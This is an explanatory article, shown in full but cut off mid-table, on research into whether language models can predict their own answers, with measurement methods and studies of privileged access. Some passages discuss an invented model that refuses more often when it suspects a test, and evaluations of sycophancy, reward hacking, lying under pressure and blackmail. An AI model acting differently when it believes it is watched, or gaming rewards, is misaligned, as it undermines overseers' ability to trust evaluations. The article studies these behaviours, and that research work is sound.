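# Reflective predictions by language models: what a model's forecasts of its own answers reveal about the conditions behind them

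## What a model predicts when it predicts its own answers

A reflective prediction, or self-prediction, is a language model's forecast of what it would answer to a given prompt, or how often it would give a particular answer. A chat model assigns a probability to every possible answer and samples one, so it can answer the same question differently each time. The probabilities also depend on the prompt's wording, any accompanying document, and what the model infers about its situation. A reflective prediction is a claim about those probabilities, and anyone can check it by giving the model the same prompt many times and counting its answers.

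*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) points out that tests of a model's behaviour cover only a small part of the settings in which it will be used. Developers may therefore be tempted to ask the model how it would behave in the rest. Whether they should believe its answers is an open question, which researchers study under several names, including self-modelling, self-knowledge and introspection.

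In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, a model made by Anthropic, a short programming exercise to consider. The task was to write a function that reads groups of nested parentheses and returns the deepest level of nesting in each. They asked the model for the probability that its code, over many attempts, would call any of a list of Python's built-in functions. The model answered 0.92 and explained that nearly everyone tracks the deepest level with max(). But of the five solutions the researchers sampled from it separately, one called max() and four did the comparison by hand.

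In a second case with the same model, the question came from BBQ, a test of social bias, and asked which of two men in a clothes shop had no interest in fashion. The researchers told the model that the official answer was A and asked how likely its own answer was to match. The model wrote that it might lean towards B, "not enough information", but still gave a probability of 0.6. All five of its sampled answers were B.

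Zeng and colleagues chose both cases as examples of failure, so they don't show how often such errors occur. Five samples also give only a rough estimate. With one hit in five, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 72%. If the true rate were 92%, though, one hit or none would occur only about once in 5,000 sets of five.

### The answer distribution and how to measure it

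The answer distribution p(y|x) is the set of probabilities with which a model gives each possible answer y to a fixed prompt x. Zeng and colleagues write the same distribution as M(·|p), where p is the prompt. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) uses π(a|s) for it, borrowing from reinforcement learning, where a policy π gives the probability of an action a in a state s.

A model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

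p(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The model then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to the tokens' probabilities, and moves on to the next. The temperature, T, is a setting outside the network that adjusts these probabilities. At T = 1 they are unchanged. Lower values make the most likely token even more likely, and at T = 0 it is always chosen. Higher values make the probabilities more even.

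How much the temperature matters depends on the gap between the top two scores, or logits. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose between options with stated probabilities and found a gap of more than 14 on some of these tasks. A gap of 14 means odds of about 1.2 million to one at T = 1 and about 1,100 to one at T = 2, the highest setting available. A 70/30 split would require a temperature near 17. With a gap that large, the model gives the same answer almost every time at any temperature a user can choose. When the gap is small, the distribution depends on both the model and the temperature, so a forecast that ignores the temperature is incomplete.

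There are three ways to get at the distribution.

Token probabilities are the most direct measure of a model's answers. If each possible answer begins with a different token, the experimenter can read the probabilities off the model's output without sampling. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of the numbers models choose when asked for a random one, holds the prompt fixed and measures the entire distribution rather than sampling from it. This helps with rare answers, because one with a probability of one in a thousand will probably not appear in 200 calls. However, the probabilities come from a single point in the text. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, read moral choices from the first token and acknowledge that it comes before any reasoning, and that models that elaborate first can reach different conclusions. Companies may also release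 only part of the distribution. Jang and colleagues worked with GPT-4o's twenty most likely tokens.

In repeated sampling, the experimenter treats the model as a black box, sends it the same prompt many times and counts the answers. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls, and 200 calls are enough to estimate that rate to within about six percentage points. Each call has to be a fresh conversation, because a second answer in the same conversation is also conditioned on the first and so is not another draw from p(y|x). *Failure to Mix* (2025), which asked models to answer "1" with a set probability, also had them give two responses within one call, and the second response shifted in a way consistent with the model reading its first response and compensating for it.

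Sampling can also give a misleading picture of a model's answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to "pick a word", eight times each in fresh conversations, and "serendipity" made up 46% of the answers. That figure describes the whole panel, not the answer distribution of any one model, and eight draws from a single model can only give its rates in steps of 12.5 percentage points. Parikh also notes that providers do not consistently honour the temperature a user requests, so two models nominally at T = 1 may be running at different temperatures.

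The remaining way to get a model's distribution over its answers is to ask for it. The model then writes out a list of possible answers with probabilities, called a verbalised distribution. *SelfReflect*, a proposed measure of how well models do this, starts from the idea that a fully transparent model would summarise all the options it considers possible and how likely each is. A verbalised distribution is the model's report of its own behaviour, so it needs to be checked against token probabilities or repeated sampling, which measure that behaviour.

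When a model describes a distribution, it may be describing the one it was told to follow rather than the one its answers follow. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It answered A in all 200 calls, but when asked to describe the distribution, it gave 0.7 and 0.3. That description matched the instruction but would have been wrong as a forecast of its own answers.

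### The prediction has a prompt of its own

A self-prediction is scored against the object-level answer, which is the answer the model gives when asked a question x. The prediction comes from a different prompt, q(x), which quotes or describes x and then asks what the answer would be. The answer is a draw from p(·|x), and the prediction is a draw from p(·|q(x)). Zeng and colleagues run the two independently, so the model produces each without a record of the other.

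The same network forecasts and answers, but from different inputs. A condition is anything the answer distribution depends on: a phrase in the prompt, a document, an assumption about who is asking. Small changes in conditions can shift the answers considerably. When Parikh told the panel to name a painter in one word, 59% of the answers were Picasso. When he dropped the length limit, Vincent van Gogh led. If a forecasting prompt included "which painter would you name?" but left out the one-word instruction, the model would be forecasting the wrong distribution, and the error would be wrongly attributed to its forecasting ability.

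The two prompts often differ in whether the model can reason before answering. Naphade and colleagues gave models ethical dilemmas with two possible actions and estimated each model's real choice by averaging over ten runs in which it reasoned at length first. They then had the model predict that choice without reasoning. The prediction could match simply because the model would choose the same action with or without reasoning. So they also had the model answer the dilemma directly, without reasoning or any mention of prediction, and checked whether the prediction was closer than this direct answer to the choice it made after reasoning.

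A model might arrive at its forecast by self-simulation, which means computing internally the answer it would give and reading off the property in question, or it might draw on general knowledge of how assistants behave. Experimenters try to distinguish such possibilities by varying q(x) while holding the rest fixed. In a generic-subject control, they ask the same prediction question about AI assistants in general instead of about "you". For instance, Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama-3.3-70B how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back, and how often a capable AI assistant would. For the school subject they use as an illustration, it gave 0% both times. If the two versions predict the model's behaviour equally well, asking about "you" has not improved the prediction.

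Another variation is the counterfactual self-prediction, a forecast of whether the answer would differ if a stated part of the prompt were different. Zeng and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether its code for finding the largest item in a list would start to use explicit loops if the prompt also told it to introduce three helper variables named for_, while_ and range_. The model predicted that it would not, since it could assign the variables and still call max(). Two of five samples used a loop under the original prompt, and all five did under the edited one. To get this right, a model has to forecast the distribution of its answers under each prompt and compare the two.

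### When the condition is hidden

So far the conditions have been visible in the prompt. Now suppose the answer depends on something that the prompt leaves open, and write c for the possible states of affairs. The answer distribution is then a mixture:

p(y|x) = Σ_c p(c|x) p(y|x,c)

The probability a model predicts for its own answer y is the sum, over all states of affairs, of how often it gives y in that state multiplied by the weight it puts on that state.

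The numbers in the following example are invented. A model receives a borderline request, and c is whether the conversation is a safety test or comes from a real user. (Researchers call a model's recognition or belief that it is under test evaluation awareness, and it is a real candidate for c.) The model refuses 90% of the time when it thinks it is being tested and 40% of the time when it thinks the user is real. "Thinks" is shorthand for whatever in the network makes the difference. It gives a test 60% probability. Its overall refusal rate is

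0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70

A model that refuses 80% of the time in a test and 60% of the time with a real user, and considers the two equally likely, also has a refusal rate of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70. A model that ignores whether it is being tested and refuses 70% of the time regardless has the same rate. There are three unknown quantities and one observed number, so no amount of sampling from the original prompt can distinguish these models. If any of them predicts "I would refuse 70% of the time", the prediction is perfect, but we can't infer the condition from it.

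Suppose the experimenter tells each model that the user is real, and each accepts this. The model that refuses 90% of the time in tests and 40% of the time with real users drops from 70% to 40%. The model with rates of 80% and 60% drops to 60%, and the model that refuses equally often in both cases stays at 70%. However, a rate of 40% after the statement also fits a model that always refuses in tests and gives a test even odds under the original prompt, because 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70. To tell this model from the first, the experimenter can run the prompt again and say that it is a test. If the model then refuses 90% of the time, the weight it gave to a test under the original prompt must be (0.70 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.6.

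All of this assumes that the model believes what it reads. If the assurance only lowers the 90/40 model's probability of a test from 60% to 20%, the model will refuse 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 50% of the time, and an experimenter who assumes it fully believed the assurance will mistake 50% for its refusal rate with real users. The added sentence may also change behaviour directly, without changing the model's estimate of who is asking. The meaning of p(c|x) also depends on whether the model reasons in text before it answers. If it does, c can be an actual event: the model concludes in its reasoning that this is a test in some samples and not in others, and someone can count them. If the model answers at once, no such event takes place, and p(c|x) is a way of describing the network that need not match any quantity inside it.

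A hidden condition is one that changes the answer but appears neither in the answer nor in the model's account of it. It can make a self-prediction wrong in a way that looks like ignorance. For example, when asked how often it would refuse, the 90/40 model might assume a real user is sending the request and predict 40%. If the measured rate is 70%, the forecast is 30 points too low, even though 40% is exactly right for a real user. The error is in the weight on c, which the forecasting prompt set differently from the original prompt.

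Averages over conditions can mislead even when the experimenter knows what the conditions are. Wasson and colleagues had five models judge which of two moral violations was worse, at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation, which gave twelve sets of choices per model. Pooling all twelve sets gave a clear ranking of moral principles for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, but none of the three had produced its pooled ranking in any single set. A model that reported its pooled ranking as its own would therefore describe its choices inaccurately for every set.

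### Scoring a forecast

For yes-or-no questions and questions with a few options, the natural score is accuracy, the share of forecasts that match what the model did. Accuracy means little without a baseline. If an edit to the prompt changes a model's answer in only 5% of cases, always forecasting "no change" is right 95% of the time. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a dummy predictor, which uses the overall pattern of the model's behaviour but no information about the individual example. For these questions, it always guesses the most common outcome. They call the difference skill, and a skill of zero means that the forecasts contained no information specific to the case.

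The score for a forecast of a rate is 1 − (r − g)², where r is the reported rate and g the measured one. This scale is lenient. The forecast of 0.92 against a measured 0.20 scores 0.48, and the forecast of 0.6 for something that never happened scores 0.64. Both are worse than answering 0.5 to every question, which never scores below 0.75.

With a whole set of conditions there is more to measure. Blandfort and Pawar take, for example, each subject in a large multiple-choice exam as a condition, measure how often the model gives up a correct answer in that subject, and compare the measured rates y_i with the predicted rates ŷ_i over C conditions. The signed bias is (1/C) Σ (ŷ_i − y_i), and a negative value means that the forecasts run low. The mean absolute error, (1/C) Σ |ŷ_i − y_i|, ignores the direction of the misses. Their main measure is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1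 and captures whether the forecasts rise and fall with the measured rates. An invented example shows how far these can come apart. A model refuses 20%, 50% and 80% of the time under three conditions:

| Forecasts | Signed bias | Mean absolute error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 40%, 70% | −10 points | 10 points | 1 |
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 0 | 20 points | undefined, scored as 0 |
| 80%, 50%, 20% | 0 | 40 points | −1 |

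The forecasts in the top row are all too low but rank the conditions correctly. Those in the bottom row have no bias, yet they rank the conditions in exactly the reverse order. Constant forecasts are common enough that it matters how they are scored. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted 0% for every subject in the exam. Blandfort and Pawar score such a forecast as zero because it doesn't rank the conditions.

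A model's forecasts are calibrated when the stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time. The forecasts in the middle row of the table are calibrated, since the model's forecast was 50% each time and the refusal rates average 50%, but they don't distinguish one condition from another. To compare two distributions, Jang and colleagues use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcomes in common. If a model always answers A, a forecast of 70% A and 30% B is 0.3 away from its actual distribution.

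None of these scores can reach its maximum when the measured rates are noisy. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate a noise ceiling for each evaluation, which is the correlation a perfect predictor could achieve with the available samples. They drop cases where the behaviour is too noisy or too close to constant to rank. Without a ceiling, a low correlation could mean either that the model predicts its behaviour poorly or that the measured rates contain too little signal to predict.

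### Prediction, privileged access and explanation

A good score shows that the forecast matched the behaviour, but not where the forecast came from. Privileged access is a model's ability to learn something about itself that an equally informed outside observer could not learn as well. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, illustrate the idea with hunger. A person knows they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while others have to rely on outward signs. For language models they set a stricter test. An observer who sees only the model's input and output texts must be unable to recover a fact about the model reliably, and the model must be able to access that fact through its internal states.

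After writing a sentence, models can sometimes tell whether their sampling temperature was high or low, which looks like a reading of an internal setting. But a model told to write a "crazy" sentence tends to report a high temperature whatever the real setting, because its report follows the style of the text. A different model that reads the same prompt and sentence can guess the temperature just as well, so the report doesn't demonstrate privileged access. A test of privileged access therefore needs an outside predictor with the same information, but a fair comparison is hard to arrange because the two models differ in general ability as well as in which one is predicting its own behaviour.

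A model can predict its own answers correctly without explaining them correctly. Zeng and colleagues state that their labels show whether a report predicts the model's input and output behaviour, not whether it reveals the mechanism that produced the behaviour. Jack Lindsey similarly says in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) that success at predicting one's own outputs does not demonstrate explicit awareness of the processing behind them. Suppose the 90/40 model says that it would refuse 70% of the time because the request is dangerous. The figure is right, and the danger may be part of the reason. But if the refusal rate falls to 40% once the model learns that the user is real, the danger cannot be the whole reason, because the request has not changed.

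## The case that a model has special access to its own answers

Researchers who credit models with privileged access argue that an outside observer can only extrapolate from answers it has seen, while the model can run the computation on a new prompt. If the model predicts its own answers better than an equally informed outsider does, they argue, the extra accuracy comes from something only the model has.

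Early evidence was modest. Laine and colleagues (2024) included self-prediction in the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that several models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, did somewhat well on it, but a model can do that by knowing what any competent model would say.

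In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) centred their experiment on the comparison with an outsider, and most later work on the question starts from theirs. A revised version (2025) appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had tried a similar comparison on a narrower question, whether a model can predict that it will get a fact right. Their results were mixed but generally positive.

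### One letter of an answer

Binder and colleagues call a fact about a model introspective if the model reports it correctly and a stronger model, given the first one's training data and the same question, does not. "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" fails this test because many models can work it out. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" probably fails too, since the model is likely to have read it somewhere. "I am bad at three-digit multiplication" might pass, but it would fail if the training data contained so much negative feedback on multiplication that another model could draw the same conclusion. The researchers couldn't give the second model a company's training data, so they gave it thousands of examples of the first model's behaviour instead.

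In one of the paper's examples, the researchers give the model the prompt "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji" and it answers "Togo". In a separate conversation, they ask the model what the second character of its response would be if it had received this prompt. The correct forecast is "o".

They ask for a property of the answer because, if they asked for the whole answer, the model could ignore the hypothetical wording and just answer the question about countries. They also forbid written reasoning, because a model that first wrote "Togo" could then read the "o" from its own text. Without written reasoning, the model has to arrive at "Togo" and extract the letter in a single forward pass (one run through the network's layers).

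The list has no correct continuation, so different models are likely to continue it differently. But another model that wrongly predicted Honduras would still output "o" and be scored correct. Such lucky matches are common with single letters, so the researchers compare every score with that of a predictor that always guesses the most common result for that type of prompt.

They then trained the models further, or fine-tuned them, on about 30,000 questions of this sort with the correct forecasts. They used six types of prompt for training, including sequences of countries and sentences from Wikipedia, and another six for testing, including sequences of animals. The properties were the same in both sets, so a model trained to forecast the second letter of a country's name might be tested on the second letter of an animal's.

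Before this training, the models did about as well as guessing the most common result. The training raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the new types of prompt from 32.6% to 49.4%, and that of Meta's Llama 70B from 26.4% to 48.5%. For comparison with an outside model, the researchers trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples about the first.

| Model being predicted | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the outsider |
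|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| GPT-4 | 48.6% | 34.9% (GPT-4o) |

GPT-4o was the more capable model overall, yet it predicted Llama 70B's answers about 17 points less accurately than Llama did. Capability can't explain why each model predicted its own answers better than the other model could. For the older GPT-3.5, however, the advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 points.

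Binder and colleagues checked several other explanations. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama stopped improving meaningfully after 10,000 examples and levelled off at 35.2%, so a lack of examples does not explain the outsider's errors. Some prompts addressed GPT-4o as "you" while asking about another model, but replacing "you" with "another model" raised its accuracy on GPT-4 only from 34.9% to 35.7%. The models were also not following simple rules, such as repeating the last item in a list, because a capable outsider would have learned those too.

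### Forecasting rates, and forecasting after a change

The training examples contained only the answer each model gave at temperature 0, so they carried no information about how often it would give a different one. Binder and colleagues tested whether the forecasts reflected those rates anyway. Suppose a model, when asked to name an animal, says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If its forecasts reflect those rates, it should predict "a" as the second letter 70% of the time and "e" 30%.

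One test sampled 20 answers and 20 forecasts for each of 1,000 prompts at temperature 1 and measured the average gap between the two sets of rates. On animal sequences, Llama 70B had a gap of 23.0 points before training and 8.7 after it. GPT-4o, trained on the same examples about Llama, only reduced the gap to 21.3. The effect was weaker for Llama on other properties. The forecast rates come from repeated one-letter forecasts, and the model never states a percentage. Whether a single pass can represent a whole distribution is a separate dispute.

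In the last experiment, the researchers took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict its answers and changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training also shifted its answers to other prompts, and none of the examples asked for a forecast. On prompts where the answer had changed, the model's forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. If the model had merely memorised facts about its old answers, its forecasts should have kept matching those answers.

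The results behind this average vary widely by question. When the question was whether the model's choice would fit a described ethical stance, the forecasts matched the new behaviour 76% of the time and the old 24%. These figures add up to 100% because a forecast on a yes-or-no question that misses the new answer must match the old one, so random guessing would give 50% for each. For the third letter of the answer, the figures were 24.9% and 18.3%, a much smaller shift. Binder and colleagues call the experiment indirect evidence. No other model forecast the model's answers for comparison, and they rely on the argument that another model trained on the same data would be unlikely to change in the same way.

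### Where the advantage stops

The fine-tuned models did no better than always guessing the most common result when they predicted the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of their response. Accuracy also fell sharply after the first word of an answer. GPT-4o correctly predicted the first word 61.6% of the time, the second 15.1% and the third 8.6%.

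Binder and colleagues also tested how well models could predict whether a model would abandon its answer when a user replied "Are you sure?". Llama 70B, trained on its own reactions, predicted them with 74.5% accuracy, well above the 50% baseline. GPT-4o, trained on the same reactions, reached 76.5%. Llama's reactions were therefore predictable, but Llama had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting them. This result is more relevant to hidden conditions than the results about letters, because it concerns how an answer depends on something in the conversation.

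The skill also failed to generalize beyond similar tasks. On Laine and colleagues' dataset, the fine-tuned models improved on Predict Tokens, which resembles the training task, but not consistently on the other tasks. They also did not clearly improve at coordinating with copies of themselves. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks the models succeeded on have no practical use, since anyone who wants to know the second letter of an answer can run the prompt and look.

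### Is the hypothetical just the question in other words?

Readers who discussed the paper online objected that a model should obviously agree with itself more than with another model. One compared this to fitting a linear regression and a logistic regression to each half of a randomly split dataset. If the two linear models resembled each other more than either resembled a logistic one, that would not show that linear regression has insight into itself. On this view, asking "What would be the second letter of your response?" is equivalent to asking "What is the second letter of the next country?". The model continues the list in its own way both times, so its answers can match without self-knowledge.

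The researchers replied that the two questions have different answers. The original prompt produces "Togo" and the hypothetical produces "o", so the model has to do an extra computation. They added that models are poor at the task before fine-tuning, which would be strange if the hypothetical only rephrased the original prompt. The sceptics responded that fine-tuning may teach the model to ignore "suppose you were asked" and treat the rest as an ordinary two-step question. One of the researchers agreed that those words may not matter and that the important part is the question about the letter.

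The extra computation shows that the task takes two steps, but not that either step is about the model. Models can sometimes name the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing down who that president was, and people don't usually call that introspection. The researchers argued that the difference lies in what the first step retrieves. Any capable model can learn who the president's mother was, but GPT-4o saw thousands of Llama's answers and still could not predict what Llama would say next. This is a good reply if introspection means access to facts about oneself that an outsider can't know as well, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks introspection requires a model of oneself.

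One of the sceptics suggested a way to test whether a model predicts its answers by running the computation that would produce them or by using a description of itself. A person who knows they dislike violent films can predict that they would pan a slasher film without composing the review in their head. A model with a similar description of itself should be able to predict the sentiment of its review in the same way. The fine-tuned models failed to predict sentiment, so they seem to be doing something more like running the computation than using a self-description.

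### Access without awareness

Binder and colleagues speculate that the explanation is self-simulation, but they did not look inside the networks. In their illustration, a model has to give the second letter of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount". The network's earlier layers compute "Fuji", the word the model would have produced if it had received only that phrase, and later layers extract the "u".

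The failures fit this account. A film review runs to hundreds of words, and each word depends on the ones before it, so a model is unlikely to be able to simulate it in a single pass. The extraction step may also lose information. In three of the four models tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 70B, accuracy was slightly higher for the first word than for its first letter, even though the word determines the letter. The averages may cover different prompts, so this is only weak evidence. But the researchers also mentioned in the online discussion that GPT-3.5 can reproduce its own answers fairly well but struggles to extract a property from them.

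*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) separates privileged access from second-order computation, two conditions that such studies tend to treat as one. It accepts that self-simulation meets the first, because nobody can recover the simulated response from the prompt alone. For example, the network's weights determine that it continues "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with Togo, but a reader who sees only the list can't derive that answer.

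Awareness of one's own processing would require more than self-simulation. Someone asked which word they would say after "salt and" will probably say "pepper" to themselves and report it. Their answer is reliable, and they got it in a way that wasn't open to anyone else, but they have learned nothing about how their memory produced the word. A self-simulating model likewise has the output of the process but no description of it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* similarly interprets the self-prediction results as privileged access to the model's own learned abstractions.

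Self-simulation would capture the effects of hidden conditions without identifying them. The invented 90/40 model, for example, refuses more often when it suspects a test. If the forecasting prompt leaves that suspicion unchanged, the simulation will include its effect, and the model will forecast its overall refusal rate correctly. An outsider who didn't know about the suspicion would have to learn the rate from examples. But the forecast wouldn't mention the test, and the model might be unable to name it as a reason.

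### Models that had no practice

Binder and colleagues' models needed a lot of training before they predicted themselves well, so it remains unclear whether models without that training have this kind of access and use it. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, looked for it without fine-tuning the models or asking them to describe themselves. He borrowed this approach from research on animals, which can't describe themselves in words.

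In his Second Chance game, a model first answers a set of difficult questions. One asks when the designer Dennis Ichiyama took up a post at a museum of wood type, with four years to choose from. Later the model sees the question again with its own answer blanked out. The prompt says that the answer was wrong, even if it was right, and tells the model to choose a different one. To comply, the model has to work out which answer it would have given and avoid it.

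Since new wording alone can change an answer, Ackerman also ran a neutral version in which the earlier response had been "lost in transmission" and the model had to choose again. His score is the increase in the switching rate from the neutral version to the game, divided by the largest increase possible. If a model switched 20% of the time under the neutral prompt and 50% in the game, it would score (50 − 20) / (100 − 20), or about 0.38.

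Many models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as much as they should have. Ackerman then considered how a model might raise its score without anticipating its own answer. A model that chose at random would do no better than chance on the questions it had originally got wrong, but all the models with raised scores did better. A model that picked implausible options wouldn't favour the answer it had originally ranked second, but most models favoured it. A model that added noise to its choice would have more spread-out probabilities than before. Of the twelve models whose token probabilities he could read, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had raised scores that none of these strategies could explain on both sets of questions.

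The models switched answers more often when they had been uncertain, which is hard to reconcile with simple self-simulation. A model that can identify which answer to avoid should avoid it most reliably when it was most certain of it. Ackerman concludes that if the models are simulating themselves, they are not doing it the way people do. A model may also identify its preferred answer but fail to suppress it, in which case the game underestimates what it can identify. The game also has no outside predictor for comparison, and a model that avoided the most plausible option without considering its own earlier answer would do well too.

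His other game, Delegate, tests whether models can tell how likely they are to be right. The model can answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate whose record it has seen. With controls for how difficult a question looks, a model's choices correlated at most 0.3 with whether it had answered correctly before. For the best model, they correlated at nearly 0.5 with how uncertain its earlier answer had been. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to beat its better member, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Nearly 30% of the answers models gave in the game differed from the ones they had given outside it, so some of what looks like poor self-knowledge may come from models changing their answers.

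Naphade and colleagues also tested models without fine-tuning, and they did compare each model's predictions about itself with other models' predictions about it. They tested eleven models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 Fast. Their benchmark includes the ethical dilemmas, in which a model predicts what it will choose after reasoning, and three other tasks. In these, a model predicts a given word of its own response, identifies which of several similar prompts led to a text it wrote, or writes ten clues to a secret word for a fresh copy of itself to guess. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

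This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The outsiders were not equally informed, because they had no examples from the model they were predicting. An average over other models is also easier to beat than the best of them. In the clue game, every model scored above 90%, which leaves little room for differences. In the word task, scores ranged from 38.2% to 60.4%, far above the scores of Binder and colleagues' models on the second and third words. But the paper describes the task as covering the first ten words in one place and the first three in another. This matters because the task is easier when the first word has more weight.

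The result for GPT-5.2 on the dilemmas is more interesting. Naphade and colleagues measured how far the model's prediction, p′, and its immediate answer, p*, were from p, the choice it made after reasoning. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_a p(a) ln(p(a) / q(a))

The divergence is zero when two distributions are identical. If a model chooses action A 90% of the time after reasoning, predicts 80%, and chooses A 50% of the time when it answers immediately, the divergence from its reasoned choices is about 0.04 for the prediction and 0.37 for the immediate answers. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. Since the model wrote no reasoning before predicting, the researchers conclude that it already had access to where its reasoning would lead.

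To see how this might work, the researchers examined a smaller model, Qwen3-32B. They compared its internal state when it answered a dilemma immediately with its state when it predicted the answer it would give after reasoning, and found that the two diverged at layer 60. Attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next step, was more spread out at that layer when the model was predicting. Transferring this pattern to the run in which the model answered immediately accounted for 23.9% of the difference between the two answers. The researchers call the effect attention diffusion and conjecture that it makes the model consider the dilemma more broadly, as it would if it reasoned in writing.

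That may be right, but the prompt asking for a prediction is several sentences longer than the one asking for an immediate answer, which would probably spread attention out anyway. A broader reading of the dilemma could also bring the prediction closer to the reasoned answer even if the model had no access to its own tendencies. The instruction to imagine a careful, step-by-step answer might by itself produce a more careful answer.

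In another experiment, Naphade and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to respond to certain questions with arbitrary words. The model also got better at predicting its first or second word, which it had not been trained to do. They take this as a sign that models learn to predict themselves from ordinary training. But the correct forecast is the same word the model had learned to give in response to the question, so it could succeed by ignoring the request for a forecast. Binder and colleagues ruled out this shortcut by asking for a property of the answer.

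### Later comparisons with an outsider

Other researchers have since repeated the comparison on different tasks, with conflicting results. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, learned to predict their own and each other's behaviour, including how changes to a prompt would affect it. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested explanations. Models explained their own answers, other models explained the same answers, and a further model used the explanations to predict behaviour. The models' own explanations were more useful for this, even when the other model was stronger. Some of that advantage may come from seeing their own written reasoning, but it also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason in writing before they answer. A survey,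 *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed.

The size of the models may explain part of the disagreement, since GPT-3.5 had almost no advantage in the original experiment either. The task may also matter, since Llama 70B had a clear advantage in predicting letters and words but none in predicting whether pushback would change its answer, and the two small models had none on a related question. But *Would this change your answer?* also cites work by Li and colleagues (2026) that found privileged access when models predicted the effect of hints, so this isn't a firm pattern.

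The case for special access also depends heavily on which outside predictor the model is compared with. Song and colleagues (2025) argue that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and a model is most similar to itself. Blandfort and Pawar object to using the imitator as the outsider because it has only a limited set of examples to learn from. They consider the measured behaviour of other models a harder baseline to beat.

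## The case that a model describes AI assistants in general

The text used to train language models contains a lot about AI assistants, including what they refuse, how they apologise, and how easily they give in when a user objects. A model asked to predict its own behaviour could answer from this general picture. Its answer would often be right, because assistants from different companies behave alike in many ways. But another model could have given the same answer and been right for the same reason, so the accuracy wouldn't show that the model has any information specific to itself.

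The most extensive evidence for this view comes from Blandfort and Pawar, who had models predict how often they would do something across many situations. That is closer to what a developer wants to know than a letter or a word of a single answer, which is what Binder and colleagues had models predict.

### Nine evaluations and twelve models

Three of the nine evaluations use questions from the same multiple-choice exam. They measure how many questions a model gets right, how often it abandons a correct answer when challenged (sycophancy), and how often it picks an answer it believes is wrong because the exam awards more points for it (reward hacking). A fourth, DiscrimEval, varies the applicant's demographics in decisions about loans, jobs and parole. In two more, the model plays an airline agent whose customer demands something the rules forbid, and the evaluations record whether it breaks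 the rules or transfers the customer to a human. The remaining three cover the use of forbidden tools, lying under pressure, and extreme scenarios in which the model could use blackmail.

In the exam evaluations, each subject is a condition, and the sycophancy evaluation has 20 questions per subject. In the blackmail evaluation, each of the 24 combinations of scenario, goal and threat is a condition, and its rate is the share of 20 samples in which the model misbehaved.

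Six of the twelve entries are small and mid-size models, such as Llama-3.3-70B. The other six come from Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered once with written reasoning and once without.

The researchers estimated the noise ceiling by simulating two measurements of each set of rates, correlating the results, and taking the square root of that correlation. If the correlation is 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8, and a forecast that correlates at 0.4 with the measured rates reaches half the ceiling. The researchers excluded 15 of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation because the simulated correlation fell below 0.5 or the model's behaviour never varied. They excluded nine of these because the model did not misbehave in any condition.

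They also guarded against choosing prompts that happened to give the result they expected. For eight of the evaluations, they set aside some conditions as a test set, used the rest to choose the wording of each question, and wrote down thirteen expected outcomes. Then they scored the test set once. Nine of the expected outcomes occurred, one partly occurred, and three did not.

### More information helps, but "you" does not

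With only a description of the situation, the models' predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour at +0.04. When a model also saw its own measured rates in other conditions, the figure rose to +0.19. In the most generous version, it saw the exact questions on which the researchers had measured it, and reached +0.24. The controls did at least as well at every level:

| What the predictor sees | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Outside source |
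|---|---|---|---|
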